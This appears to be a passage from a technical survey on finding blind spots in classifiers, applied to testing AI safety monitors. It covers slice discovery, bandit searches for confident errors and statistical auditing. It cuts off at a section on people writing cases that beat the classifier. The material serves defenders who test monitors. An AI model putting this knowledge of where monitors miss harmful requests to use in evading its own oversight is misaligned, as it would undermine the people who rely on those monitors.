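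Attribute search produces slices that are easy to read, because the conditions that define a slice also describe it. Testers can also use it to compare two versions of a monitor, by subtracting the old version's loss on each input from the new version's and searching for slices where the difference is high. *CASPER* (2026) uses slices to choose which tests to rerun after a change to a system built on a language model.

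The drawback is that someone must record the right attribute in advance. A tester who had recorded the subject of each scam message but not its tone could have found only the parcel slice. Models that tag inputs automatically have reduced this work. According to *GH-ESD* (2025), HiBug2 uses a vision-language model to write descriptive tags for each object in a picture. A language model could tag requests in the same way, though its tags would still depend on what the tester thought to ask about.

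### Searching an embedding for regions full of errors

d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2022), in *The Spotlight*, search without recorded attributes. Their method uses the numbers in a neural network's final hidden layer, the last stage before the verdict, as the embedding. It then looks for a region where the average loss is as high as possible. Each input i gets a weight that falls with its distance from the region's centre μ:

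kᵢ = max(1 − τ‖xᵢ − μ‖², 0)

Here xᵢ is the input's position, and a larger τ gives a smaller region. With τ = 1, an input at distance 0.2 from the centre gets a weight of 0.96, and one at distance 0.9 gets 0.19. The program adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss, while keeping the total weight above a minimum S. Without that minimum, the region would shrink onto the single worst error. To find another region, the program reduces the losses of the inputs it has already covered and repeats the search.

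The researchers tried this on a classifier that labels reviews positive or negative, using 20,000 Amazon reviews that nobody had labelled by subject. One region contained reviews in Spanish, which the classifier consistently called negative because its training text was in English. Another contained long-winded reviews of novels. A third, which is a good example of a confident blind spot, contained reviews that mentioned returns and other customer service. The classifier confidently called these negative even when the customer was happy.

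The individual reviews with the highest loss were almost all mislabelled, with star ratings that contradicted the text. A tester who started with the most confident errors would have learned very little about the classifier. Requiring the errors to lie close together filtered out most of the mislabelled reviews, because they didn't share a subject or a style.

Spotlight returns regions one at a time. Domino instead divides the whole dataset into groups at once. It uses a mixture model, which assumes that each input belongs to one of several hidden groups and estimates what each group looks like. The program chooses the groups to maximise

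Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) · P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) · P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

The sum runs over every input i and every group j. P(Sⱼ) is the share of inputs in group j. The other three factors measure how well the input's embedding zᵢ, correct label yᵢ and verdict ŷᵢ fit the group. The exponent γ sets how much the label and verdict count compared with the embedding.

For example, a missed scam could join either of two equally large groups. Group A fits the message's embedding 20 times better than group B does. But 20% of A's members are scams and the filter passes 80% of them all, while in B both figures are 90%. The label and verdict together favour B by a factor of (0.9/0.2) × (0.9/0.8), or about 5.06. With γ = 1, the message joins A. With γ = 10, the setting in the Domino paper, that factor is raised to the tenth power, which is about 11 million, and the message joins B, where most members are also misses.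 Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering γ when the groups seem to have nothing in common and raising it when they contain too few errors.

Domino fits 25 groups and returns those where the labels and the verdicts differ most. It can also suggest names for these slices. For photographs, it uses CLIP, an embedding that places pictures and written phrases in the same space. Domino averages the embeddings in the slice, subtracts the average for the slice's most common class, and picks the phrase closest to the result from a list of several thousand. Without the subtraction, a slice of car interiors would probably just be named "car".

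PlaneSpot, from *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022), is based on the idea that groups are easier to find in fewer dimensions. It takes inputs that share the same correct label and reduces the classifier's hidden-layer activations to two dimensions. It then adds the classifier's confidence as a third dimension, with an adjustable weight, and fits a mixture model. It ranks the resulting groups by error rate times number of errors, so a group of 40 inputs with 20 errors (score 10) ranks above a group of five inputs that are all errors (score 5).

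This design carries over to monitors. The tester would run it only on harmful requests, and the confidence coordinate would separate confident misses from doubtful ones.

### Grouping errors by their cause

Two inputs can look alike and be wrong for different reasons. Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery by Clustering Influence Embeddings*, therefore group errors by the training examples that led to them. Their method, InfEmbed, estimates how much the loss on a test input z would change if the developer removed a training example z′ and retrained the model. The estimate, known as influence, is

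I(z′, z) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L is the gradient, which describes how small changes to the model's parameters would change the loss on an example, and H describes how the training loss curves around the current parameters. Doing this for every training example gives each test input a very long list of influences. InfEmbed compresses the list to about a hundred numbers and sorts inputs with similar numbers into the same group.

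In a simplified case that uses only the last layer, the similarity of two inputs has two factors:

(y − p)ᵀ(y′ − p′) × xᵀx′

The first factor compares the model's errors on the two inputs, where y is the correct answer and p the predicted probabilities. The second measures how similarly the model represents them. The first factor is 1.92 for two harmful requests that a monitor scores at 0.02, but only 0.04 for one of those and a harmful request that the monitor correctly scores at 0.98. Confident misses therefore tend to be grouped together.

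Wang and colleagues applied InfEmbed to a classifier that sorts news stories into four subjects and had made 475 errors on 7,600 stories. They asked for 25 groups. In each of nine groups, which held 452 stories in total, the classifier was right at most 10% of the time. One group held 45 business stories that the classifier had labelled world news, perhaps because they named foreign countries. In another group of 139, most of the errors were stories about technology companies that the dataset labelled science and technology and the classifier labelled business, which may well have been correct.

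The classifier may get some business stories about foreign countries right, even though its accuracy in the group of 45 is 0%. The PlaneSpot paper gives the example of a classifier that is right on 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A method that returns only the other 10% makes the classifier's accuracy on such pictures look like zero. InfEmbed is especially prone to this problem because it uses the errors to form the groups. The tester needs to collect all the examples that fit a group's description, including those the classifier got right, before quoting an error rate.

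InfEmbed also identifies the training examples that most harmed the model's performance on a group. In a test on X-rays, the researchers added a mark to all the training images of one age group so that the model would learn to rely on it. About 80% of the most harmful examples InfEmbed identified carried the mark. This can help a developer repair a monitor, but an outside tester usually can't run the method because it requires the training data and access to the model's internals. Domino needs only verdicts from the monitor, so an outside tester can run it with an embedding from another source.

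In *CB-SLICE*, Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object that descriptions like Domino's come from a separate model, so they may give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the error. Their method instead looks for causes in concept bottleneck models, which score a list of named concepts and then base the verdict on those scores. A model for skin cancer might score "asymmetry" and "dark skin" before it classifies a mole as dangerous or harmless.

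CB-SLICE first finds the concepts that matter most to the errors by switching each concept on or off and measuring how much the verdict changes. It then groups the errors by their scores on those concepts, favouring groups that share both the true concepts and the predicted ones. Finally, it switches concepts again to find which ones most affect whether an input belongs to a group, and uses these as the group's keywords. Konforti and colleagues report that the method recovers known biases better than earlier methods across several benchmarks.

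A scam filter of this kind might score "asks for money" and "claims to be a relative" before classifying a message. CB-SLICE could then show that the filter fails when it misses the claim to be a relative. However, most text guards classify text without scoring concepts first, and the method also needs correct concept labels. Because it groups only the errors, it doesn't give an error rate for each group.

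### Finding patterns in words

Text allows a more direct approach, because words can describe the slice. *Understanding and Mitigating Classification Errors Through Interpretable Token Patterns* (Hedderich, Klakow and colleagues, 2023) describes PREMISE, a program that looks for combinations of words that separate wrong verdicts from right ones. In the paper's example, a system that answers questions about pictures fails on questions containing both "how" and "many", which suggests that it can't count. The word "ducks" is also common in the questions, but PREMISE ignores it because it appears equally often in questions the system gets right and questions it gets wrong.

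A PREMISE pattern can include alternative words. In the scam example, "hi or hey" together with "can or could" and "you" matches messages 2, 4 and 6 and no others. To decide which patterns to keep, PREMISE looks for the shortest complete description of the data, counting both the patterns and the record of which verdicts were wrong. A pattern stays only if it shortens that record by more than it adds to the description. This prevents long lists of near-duplicates, a common problem with the more than ten other methods that Hedderich and colleagues compared with PREMISE on artificial data. Some of those methods failed to finish within 12 hours, and others returned thousands of patterns when the data contained only a few.

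Word patterns work best when a blind spot has a characteristic vocabulary. They would struggle with sarcasm, or with harmful requests that share a purpose but not wording. *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) instead uses two language models to write the descriptions, making them more precise with each round. In its tests, people understood a classifier's biases over 25% better from these descriptions than from examples of each group. Language models have improved greatly since 2024, so this is probably the easiest part of slice discovery to upgrade. A fluent description can still be wrong, and the message tables that a language model reads will often support more than one description, as in the scam example.

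### How often the methods find known slices

Nobody has a complete list of a real classifier's blind spots, so researchers test slice discovery by planting some. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 such tests from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. They used three ways to create a weak slice:

- **Rare cases:** one subclass made up only 1% to 10% of its class in the training data.
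- **False clues:** the training data linked the correct answer to something irrelevant.
- **Bad labels:** up to 30% of the labels in one subclass were wrong.

They then trained a classifier on the altered data and kept the test only if the classifier was at least ten points less accurate on the slice than elsewhere. In one case, they linked neckties to eyeglasses in photographs of celebrities. The resulting necktie detector correctly classified 99.1% of people without a tie, but only 51.9% of those who wore glasses. Domino found the slice, and its top ten pictures all showed people with glasses and no tie.

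Across the 1,235 tests, Domino recovered 36% of the planted slices, while no earlier method recovered more than 23%. The researchers scored Domino's names for the slices only on photographs. Its first choice was the slice's exact name or a synonym in about 35% of the photograph tests with rare cases and slightly more often in the others, which is respectable given that it had thousands of phrases to choose from. The right name was among its top ten phrases in 49% to 57% of the photograph tests, depending on the kind of slice.

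The benchmark is also fairly lenient. It scores a method by how many of the ten inputs it ranks highest in a group belong to the planted slice, so a method can do well by finding ten members of a slice that has hundreds. On photographs, when the weakness came from a false clue, sorting the inputs by label and verdict, without an embedding, did better than Domino's mixture model.

*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* introduces a stricter benchmark, SpotCheck, made of simple artificial pictures. The classifier must detect whether a picture contains a square. Other features vary, such as the background and the colour, size and texture of the shapes. The researchers define one to three blind spots, each by a combination of five to seven features, and mislabel every training picture that fits one of them. The classifier learns to misclassify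 those pictures but classifies nearly all others correctly. Because the researchers know every blind spot, they can measure what share of them a method covers and what share of the blind spots it reports are false.

The researchers ran similar tests on COCO, a collection of ordinary photographs, with looser criteria for success. The table gives the share of planted blind spots that each method found. Barlow is an older method that fits a decision tree to features from a separate image model.

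| Method | Artificial pictures | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 |
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 |

Even the best method missed about half of the blind spots in tests on photographs, and Spotlight fell from second place to third. Rankings like these depend heavily on who runs the test. Domino, PlaneSpot and InfEmbed each came first in a comparison by their own designers. d'Eon and colleagues dispute Spotlight's poor result in the Domino paper and suspect that its settings were wrong. In a partial repeat of SpotCheck, InfEmbed found 91% of the blind spots and PlaneSpot found 85%, but 15% of InfEmbed's reports were false, compared with 7% of PlaneSpot's.

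All of this evidence comes from images or medical signals. *Discover, Explain, Improve* (Hua, Jin and colleagues, 2023) builds a benchmark for text from nine datasets, including ones on grammar, sentiment and toxic comments, and three language models of that period. The benchmark lists 38 features that might explain an error, such as negation, sentence length or mention of a religion. The paper also adapts Domino's approach into a method called Edisa, which records how far each predicted probability was from the correct answer.

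One test planted a known feature among the errors and checked whether the methods grouped the errors with that feature together. Edisa and Domino performed about equally, averaging 29 and 28 on a score from 0 to 100 that combines precision and completeness. These low scores are hard to interpret because inputs with the planted feature made up half of each test set, so a random selection should have been about 50% precise.

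Another test is closer to what an operator would want. Each method learned from labelled data and then picked out likely errors in new, unlabelled data. With classifiers built on the BERT language model, 63% of Edisa's picks and 51% of Domino's were real errors, compared with 31% of random picks. Picking the verdicts with the lowest confidence also gave 51%, so Domino did no better than a simple check of confidence. Edisa did better, but it also uses confidence, so these figures don't show that it can find confident errors.

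### What makes a slice hard to recover

Rare slices are harder to find than common ones, both in the Domino tests and in SpotCheck. In SpotCheck, most methods did worse as the researchers defined blind spots with more features, which also made the blind spots rarer. This is a problem for monitors because the harmful requests that developers overlook are often rare.

All the methods that SpotCheck compared found a smaller share of a classifier's blind spots when it had more of them. Many of the failures came from merging separate blind spots into one group. A tester who looks at a merged group may see no common property and discard the group. The Domino benchmark usually plants a single weakness per classifier, so its 36% figure may be too high for a monitor with many blind spots.

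The embedding can also hide the slice. On photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the share of top-ten inputs that belonged to the slice was nearly 15 points higher with outside embeddings than with the classifier's hidden layer. This makes sense if the classifier never learned the distinction it gets wrong, because its hidden layer may then place the misses next to harmless inputs. The gap was much smaller for errors caused by false clues, which the classifier has to represent to rely on them. But in the SpotCheck experiments, methods that used the hidden layer depended less on which features defined the blind spot. A tester who can get both kinds of embedding should try each and compare the slices, as in the scam example.

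Results also depend heavily on the settings, and a tester who doesn't know the true blind spots has no reliable way to choose those settings. When Hua and colleagues raised the weight that Edisa gives to the embedding from 0.15 to 1 on the grammar data, the number of sentences it picked out as likely errors fell from 38 to one, which was not an error. In SpotCheck, two settings that performed almost equally on average found different kinds of blind spot, so a single run with the best average setting can miss blind spots that another setting would catch.

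### Errors that are not in the labelled data

Every method described here groups errors that a tester has already labelled, so it can find only the kinds of error that the labelled set includes. Wang and colleagues list this as a major limitation of InfEmbed. If the set contains no scams in which the sender poses as a relative, no choice of embedding or settings will produce that slice. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that a tool like Domino can give a false sense of security, partly for this reason.

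A few examples may not be enough either. Suppose a tester labels 500 harmful requests and the monitor missed 40 of them (8%). A blind spot that accounts for a tenth of the misses contributes four. d'Eon and colleagues used a minimum region size of 5% for text, which here means a total weight of 25 requests, so a region around those four misses would have to include many other requests. The shortage is worse for better monitors because they make fewer errors. Edisa's picks were least accurate on the strongest of the three language models, and Hua and colleagues suggest that this model had made too few errors for Edisa to learn from.

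The source of the labelled data matters as much as its size. Labels from reviews of a monitor's flags can reveal slices of false alarms but not slices of misses, which require labels for cases that the monitor passed. Labelling these cases at random takes a lot of work, so *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025) combines slice discovery with active learning, using the search to help choose what to label next.

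## Searching unlabelled records with a limited number of labels

Slice discovery needs records that already have correct labels, and a monitor's logs usually have none. Suppose a text guard passed 100,000 requests with high confidence last week, and the tester can get labels for only 500 of them. Searches built for this situation need the monitor's verdict and confidence on each request, features that describe the request, and someone to label a fixed number of requests. Most of these searches use each label to choose which request to label next.

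Estimating the number of errors is a different task from finding them. Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026), in *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, split the records into groups and sample more heavily within each group from records the classifier seems more likely to have got wrong. They then weight each error to correct for the uneven sampling. On images of handwritten digits, where the classifier was wrong about 1% of the time, 100 labels chosen this way gave an estimate about as precise as 900 random labels would. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, show that a small model can guide a similar choice of what to label when the system under test is a large language model.

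A sampling method can estimate the error rate well without finding a blind spot. These methods often use the classifier's own uncertainty to guess which verdicts are wrong, so they rarely pick confident errors. If a method is 100 times less likely than random sampling to pick a particular miss, that miss counts as 100 errors in the few samples that include it and as none in the rest.

### Dividing the records and choosing where to look

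Lakkaraju and colleagues published the first algorithm for locating confident errors. It starts by collecting every record that received the verdict of interest with confidence above a cutoff. For a monitor, these would be the confident "safe" verdicts. It then divides the records into partitions, each defined by a short list of conditions, such as "contains the word *parcel* and does not contain the word *bank*". A standard data-mining program proposes candidates, and the method works out a cost for each one:

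cost = λ₁ × (feature distance inside the group) − λ₂ × (feature distance to other groups) + λ₃ × (confidence distance inside the group) − λ₄ × (confidence distance to other groups) + λ₅ × (number of conditions)

The weights λ set how much each part counts. The method repeatedly picks the candidate that covers the most remaining records relative to its cost, until no records remain. It uses confidence as well as features because a classifier has probably applied similar logic to records that look alike and get similar scores. If it misclassifies one of them, it is more likely to have misclassified the others.

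The next step is a bandit algorithm, named after "one-armed bandit" slot machines. A gambler facing a row of machines with unknown payouts has to divide a limited number of plays between trying the less familiar machines and going back to the one that has paid best. In the search, each partition is a machine, each label is a play, and the payout is

u = (1 if the verdict was wrong, otherwise 0) − γ × (cost of the label)

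With γ = 0.2, the value in the paper's tests, and a labelling cost of 1, a wrong verdict is worth 0.8 and a right one −0.2. The algorithm first labels one random record from each partition. After that, it always samples from the partition with the highest value of

average payout + √(2 ln N / Nᵢ)

where N is the number of labels so far and Nᵢ is the number spent on partition i. The square root is a bonus for partitions about which the search has little information. Ignore labelling costs, and suppose that 30 labels have gone to three partitions. One with 8 errors in 20 labels scores 0.40 + 0.58 = 0.98. One with no errors in 5 labels scores 0 + 1.17, so it would get a label before the first one.

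Partitions also run out. Labelling removes a record from the pool, so a partition that started with many errors may have few left. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of older results:

weight = records left in the partition now / records left when the result came in

If a partition had 95 records left when a result came in and has 76 now, that result counts 76/95 = 0.8 as much as a fresh one. If nobody has sampled the partition since, the result keeps its full weight.

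### What the search gains in a small example

Suppose three partitions of 100 records contain 2, 10 and 40 errors, and the tester can label only 30 records. Random sampling finds 30 × 52/300, or about 5 errors, on average. A tester who labels three records in each partition and then labels another 21 in the partition with the most errors finds about 10 on average, 1.6 in the first nine records and 8.4 in the other 21.

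That assumes the first nine labels identify the partition with the most errors, which they often don't. The partition with 40 errors shows strictly more errors than both of the others only about 64% of the time. A tester who settles on the partition with 10 errors finds three or four errors, fewer than random sampling would.

| How the tester spends 30 labels | Errors found, on average |
|---|---|
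| At random | 5 |
| Three per partition, then 21 in the richest, if known | 10 |
| Three per partition, then 21 in the one that looks richest (ties broken at random) | 8 |
| Bandit rule, ignoring labelling costs and the discount | 7 |

The bandit figure is a rough calculation. The rule finds slightly fewer errors here because its bonus keeps sending it back to the poor partitions, which get about 14 of the 30 labels. But it is much less likely to settle on the wrong partition, and in longer searches this checking takes up a smaller share of the labels.

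### How it did on real data

Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four collections, using half of each text and image collection for training where they planted a gap.

| Data | Verdict searched | Source of confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 sentences about films | "positive" | Some groups of negative sentences were missing from training |
| 10,000 subjective and objective sentences | "objective" | A similar planted gap |
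| 50,000 Amazon reviews | "positive" | Training on electronics, testing on books |
| 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs | "cat" | All training dogs were black and no training cats were |

The researchers searched verdicts with confidence above 0.65 and obtained labels for 20% of them. They checked the partitions by measuring the entropy of the errors, which is lower when a few partitions hold most of them. In the small example above, the entropy is 0.93, compared with 1.58 for evenly spread errors. On the real data, entropy was 32% to 37% lower than when they shuffled the records among partitions of the same sizes. Grouping by both features and confidence worked better than grouping by either alone.

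They judged the bandit by its regret, the gap between its total reward and that of an ideal policy that always samples the best partition. It had the lowest regret of the bandit methods on three collections, but on the Amazon reviews a general-purpose bandit that discounts old results did slightly better. The full method also beat random sampling, sampling the least certain verdicts, and sampling the records least like the training data, even though the last of these had access to training data that the bandit did not.

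The photographs show the search working as intended. It sampled often from a partition of brown dogs and seldom from one of white cats, which the classifier had seen in training. It also sampled heavily from a partition of white chihuahuas until there were none left. But regret only ranks the methods, so a tester can't use it to estimate how many errors 100 labels would uncover.

The same approach works with groups the tester already has, such as languages or topics. Ji, Logan and colleagues (2020), in *Active Bayesian Assessment of Black-Box Classifiers*, keep a probability distribution for the accuracy of each group. At each step, they draw one random value from every distribution and label a record from the group with the lowest draw. A group with few labels has a wide distribution, so it sometimes produces the lowest draw and gets another label. The table gives the share of the test set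 they had to label to find the class on which a classifier was least accurate.

| Dataset | Classes | Random sampling | Bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (photographs) | 1,000 | 96.9% | 9.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 100 | 81.1% | 24.9% |
| 20 Newsgroups (online posts) | 20 | 53.9% | 16.9% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 10 | 90.5% | 82.8% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 8.0% | 11.6% |

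The savings are large when there are many groups to rule out. With only ten classes, the bandit saved little, and on DBpedia it needed more labels than random sampling. Even the 9.3% for ImageNet is about 4,650 labels.

### Before the first error turns up

These tests were easier than searching for a monitor's blind spots. A budget of 20% would mean 20,000 labels for the 100,000 requests in the opening example. Errors were also common in the tests, partly because the cutoff of 0.65 included verdicts that were only moderately confident.

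When errors are rare, the bandit has almost nothing to learn from. Suppose the 100,000 requests include 50 misses, all in one of 100 equal partitions. Until the search finds a miss, every partition looks the same, so it spreads its 500 labels evenly, about five to each. Its chance of finding any miss is about 23%, compared with 22% for random sampling. The advantage comes only after the first find, because a label in that partition is 100 times as likely to reveal a miss as a random one. Finer partitions would isolate the misses better, but the algorithm begins by labelling one record in each, so 1,000 partitions would require 1,000 labels, twice the budget, before it could return to any of them.

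The search also depends on errors lying close together. *Similarity Search for Efficient Active Learning and Search of Rare Concepts* (2020) describes a case where the targets were spread out. The task was to choose which Goodreads book reviews to label to train a detector of plot spoilers, which made up about 3% of the data. With 2,000 labels, every method did about as well as random selection. With 100,000, they all produced a worse detector than random selection. The paper's likely explanation is that spoilers are specific to each book, so they were spread almost evenly across the embedding. Harmful requests that share a purpose but little wording could be spread out in the same way, at least in an embedding that mostly reflects subject matter.

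### Finding new blind spots instead of more of the same

Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, object that the bandit can keep finding the same blind spot. It gets the same reward for the fiftieth error of a familiar kind as for the first of a new kind, and the familiar kind is easier to find. When they ran an ideal bandit policy on photographs of cats and dogs, most of the first five errors it found were tabby cats near a cage. The reward also does not depend on how common each kind of error is.

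As a fix for future work, Lakkaraju and colleagues suggested lowering the reward for errors of one type once the search has found enough of them. *Nonmyopic Multiclass Active Search with Diminishing Returns for Diverse Discovery* (2022) develops this idea for searches such as fraud detection and drug discovery. It allows the total value of the finds of each type to follow any rising curve that flattens out. With a square-root curve, the first error of a type adds 1 to the total and the tenth adds 0.16. However, someone has to decide which type each error belongs to, which may not be obvious from the first few.

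Bansal and Weld use similarity, so nobody has to name the kinds. Their score, the coverage utility, is

U = Σₓ cₓ × (similarity of x to the nearest error found)

The sum runs over every record x in the search, and cₓ is the classifier's confidence in its verdict on x. Similarity falls from 1 towards 0 as distance increases. Suppose there are two groups of 100 records, all with confidence 0.95, and similarity is 0.9 within a group and 0.1 between groups. The first error found in one group scores 0.95 × (90 + 10) = 95. A second error in the same group adds almost nothing, but one in the other group adds 76 because it raises 100 similarities from 0.1 to 0.9.

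Their search picks the record with the highest expected gain, which is the gain if the verdict turns out to be wrong, multiplied by the chance that it is. That chance starts from the classifier's confidence, and the search updates it for each cluster of similar records:

chance of error = (λ × starting chance + errors found in the cluster) / (λ + labels spent in the cluster)

With λ = 2 and a starting chance of 0.1, two errors in three labels raise the estimate to 2.2/5 = 0.44.

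On the same four tasks, which Bansal and Weld had to rebuild because the original data and code were not public, this search scored 24% to 46% higher than the bandit on coverage utility. The abstract reports that it came "within 60.9%" of an upper bound, meaning that it achieved 60.9% of the bound on average (63%, 59%, 74% and 48% on the four datasets). The bound is the coverage utility of a greedy search that knows in advance where every error is. The figure therefore does not measure the share of errors or blind spots found, and a search could reach it while missing an entire blind spot.

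Coverage utility, the earlier scoring rule, also has little to do with an error's own confidence. Bansal and Weld reported that their search beat labelling the least certain verdicts on all four datasets. Maurer and Bennette found the reverse when they used coverage utility to score 1,000 random samples of 1,000 records from each dataset, with 100 labels per search. This can happen because the factor cₓ in the formula is the confidence of the records near an error, not of the error itself. An error at 66% confidence surrounded by confident verdicts scores about as well as a confident error and is much easier to find.

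Finding more errors of the same kind is also useful, because a tester with only one example of each of ten blind spots can't describe any of them well. *ProbeLLM* (2026), a method for finding recurring failures in language models, aims to maximise a score that rewards both the number of distinct failure modes and the evidence collected for each. That seems the right aim for testing monitors too, although the balance between the two depends on the number of labels available.

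### Rewarding confident errors directly

Maurer and Bennette replace the coverage utility with one borrowed from facility location, the problem of where to build warehouses so that customers are close to one:

W = Σ log(1 / (1 − c_q)) − (average distance from each record to the nearest error found)

The first sum runs over the errors found, and c_q is the confidence of each wrong verdict. The reward is 1.2 for an error at 70% confidence, 4.6 at 99%, and 9.2 at 99.99%. If the classifier's confidence were accurate, a tester would need about 100 labels at 99% confidence to find one error, and the reward is the logarithm of that number. The logarithm keeps the search from using all its labels on extremely rare errors. The distance term favours errors that are spread out.

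Labelling mistakes do more harm under this reward, because one mislabelled verdict at 99.99% confidence brings more reward than seven real errors at 70% confidence combined.

Their search also estimates the chance of error differently, by refitting a logistic regression after each label. This simple statistical model uses a record's features and the verdict's confidence to predict whether the verdict is wrong. If the first few records with wrong verdicts all contain a certain word, the estimate rises for every record that contains it, whichever cluster it is in.

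Maurer and Bennette compared four searches using the standardized discovery ratio, the number of errors found divided by the number expected from the confidence scores. On the two collections of film sentences, the searches performed about equally well. The classifiers were most overconfident there just above the 0.65 cutoff, where the least-certain search, which labels the least certain verdicts first, begins. On the Amazon reviews and the photographs, the classifiers were most overconfident at higher confidence scores, and the facility-location search usually did best. Its median ratio on the photographs was 1.2 times that of the coverage search and 1.6 times that of both the bandit and the least-certain search. The results on the reviews and photographs are more relevant to testing a monitor, because testers are mostly interested in very confident errors, but the gain is modest.

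### Using fragile verdicts as a guide

The searches above learn from labels, so they have little to guide them at first. Bennette and colleagues use a signal that is available before any labelling. For each image, a program estimates the smallest change that would flip the classifier's verdict and compares it with the typical change for verdicts of the same confidence. The difference is called the adversarial distance. The labeller then receives the images whose verdicts flip most easily compared with others of the same confidence.

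The reasoning is that an easily flipped verdict may rest on a superficial clue. In the test with cats and dogs, the training photographs included no black cats. The first errors the search found were mostly dogs with light fur or on a light background, which the classifier had labelled "cat". In the images where the researchers could see which parts had mattered most to the verdict, those parts were light-coloured.

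After 20 labels on these photographs, the search had found errors at four times the rate implied by the classifier's confidence. The bandit, the coverage search and random sampling had all found them at close to the implied rate. By 50 labels, the search's ratio of actual to implied errors had fallen but was still above two. Errors became scarcer further down the list, so Bennette and colleagues suggest starting a larger search with this method and then switching to a model that learns from the labels. That would suit a search for rare misses, where the main difficulty is finding the first one.

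The evidence comes from three sets of images with planted or provoked weaknesses. Text has no direct counterpart to a small change in pixels, because replacing one word can change a request's meaning and therefore its correct label. A tester could use the guard's stability under paraphrase as a rough substitute, but the image results don't show that this would work.

The same experiments are relevant to Bansal and Weld's objection to the bandit. Each search chose 50 records from samples of 2,000, and all spread their choices about equally widely. Bennette and colleagues conclude that the searches were probably not getting stuck in pockets of errors. This is partly reassuring, but they measured the spread of all the records sent to the labeller, not the variety of the errors found. With so few labels, the bandit's bonus makes it return to every partition anyway, as in the small example. Bansal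 and Weld's concern applies more to long searches, where the bonus matters less.

### Predicting errors and betting on the result

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) combines several of these ideas. The search represents each input with an embedding and trains a group of small neural networks to predict where the system will fail, updating them after every label. If the 5% of inputs with the lowest predicted accuracy fall below a target, the search picks the next input to label from among them. Otherwise, it explores the half of the data where accuracy could plausibly be lowest.

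They combine this with a statistical test that remains valid when the tester chooses records based on earlier results and stops at any point. An ordinary test would not be valid here, because a tester who checks its p-value after every label will eventually get a "significant" result even if nothing is wrong.

The test works like a series of bets against the claim that every sizeable group meets the target. The tester starts with a stake of 1. After each label, they multiply it by the probability of that result at some lower accuracy, divided by its probability at the target. With a target of 90% and a lower value of 60%, an error multiplies the stake by 0.4/0.1 = 4, and a correct verdict multiplies it by 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. Four errors in ten labels give

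4⁴ × 0.67⁶ ≈ 22

If every group that holds at least 5% of the data meets the target, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a stake of 22 is good evidence of a weak group. This guarantee holds only if each record is drawn at random from a group of at least that size. The version that detected failures most often adjusts the lower value as it learns and spreads its initial stake over different starting points, because the first few labels are usually poor guesses.

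In one test, Zhou and colleagues used 448 graduate-level science questions and simulated a system that was weak at chemistry. A search given this weakness at the start needed only 15 to 25 labels to establish it. The adaptive search needed more labels, but it did much better than sampling plans fixed in advance, which often missed the weakness and passed the faulty system.

The other test used a system that extracts facts about patients' lives, such as unstable housing, from clinical notes. Its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The search wasn't given each input's category, but it still sampled most from the categories with low accuracy.

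These weak groups were large, with chemistry accounting for 187 of the 448 questions. If misses make up 0.1% of a monitor's confident passes, a group that holds 5% of those passes can have a miss rate of at most 2%, even if it contains every miss. The tester would have to look for much smaller groups or set a target above 98%, and either choice makes the search longer.

### Extending a slice from a few known members

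Once a search has found several similar errors, the tester may want to find the rest of the slice they belong to. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* uses active learning for this. It trains a small classifier to recognise members of the slice, and repeatedly has a labeller check the records on which that classifier is least certain. The choice of records does not depend on the monitor's confidence, and the classifier's uncertainty is a sensible guide because the classifier is still learning where the slice ends.

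The experiments use online comments from a dataset for detecting toxic language, with slices that people had already defined. Some slices were based on identity, such as comments that mention women or Christians, and others on readers' reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad". The researchers represented each comment either by the activations of Llama 3.1, an open language model, or by features that a sparse autoencoder extracted from those activations. A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks activations down into a larger set of features, few of which are active at once.

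A neural network using the plain activations had the best accuracy on the "disagree" slice, 85.8% with 250 of a possible 12,504 labels, but it required careful tuning. A simpler classifier, a linear support vector machine, reached 81.0% with 3,500 labels on the same activations and 83.0% with 1,000 labels on the sparse features. Choosing uncertain comments to label worked better than choosing a varied set or a random one.

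The simpler classifier could recognise the identity slices accurately after a few hundred labels, but it hardly improved on the "disagree" and "sad" slices with fewer than 1,000 labels. Comments about women or Christians tend to share words, while people can disagree with a comment about anything. Blind spots defined by intent or tone may therefore also need many labels. Even 85.8% accuracy is difficult to interpret, because accuracy depends on the size of the slice. If a slice makes up a fifth of the data, a classifier that labels every comment as outside the slice is 80% accurate.

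The figure of 250 labels also leaves out a large part of the work. Those labels record only whether each comment belongs to the slice. The method assumes that every comment already has a correct verdict, toxic or not, and that someone has identified a few members of the slice. A tester with unlabelled logs would have to find the first few errors by some other means, then ask the labeller both whether the monitor was wrong on each new record and whether the error resembles the earlier ones.

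## Having people and language models write cases the classifier gets wrong

The searches described so far choose from records the tester already has, so they can't find kinds of errors that the records don't contain. A monitor that hasn't launched has no logs. An older one may have logs from before anyone tried a particular kind of misuse, or its operator may have kept only the requests it flagged. Some harms are so rare that even a large log may hold no examples. Someone then has to look for new cases elsewhere or write them.

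New cases are useful for finding blind spots but not for measuring how often a monitor fails. People choose or write them because they expect the monitor to get them wrong, so it will usually do much worse on them than on live traffic.

### Paying people to beat the machine

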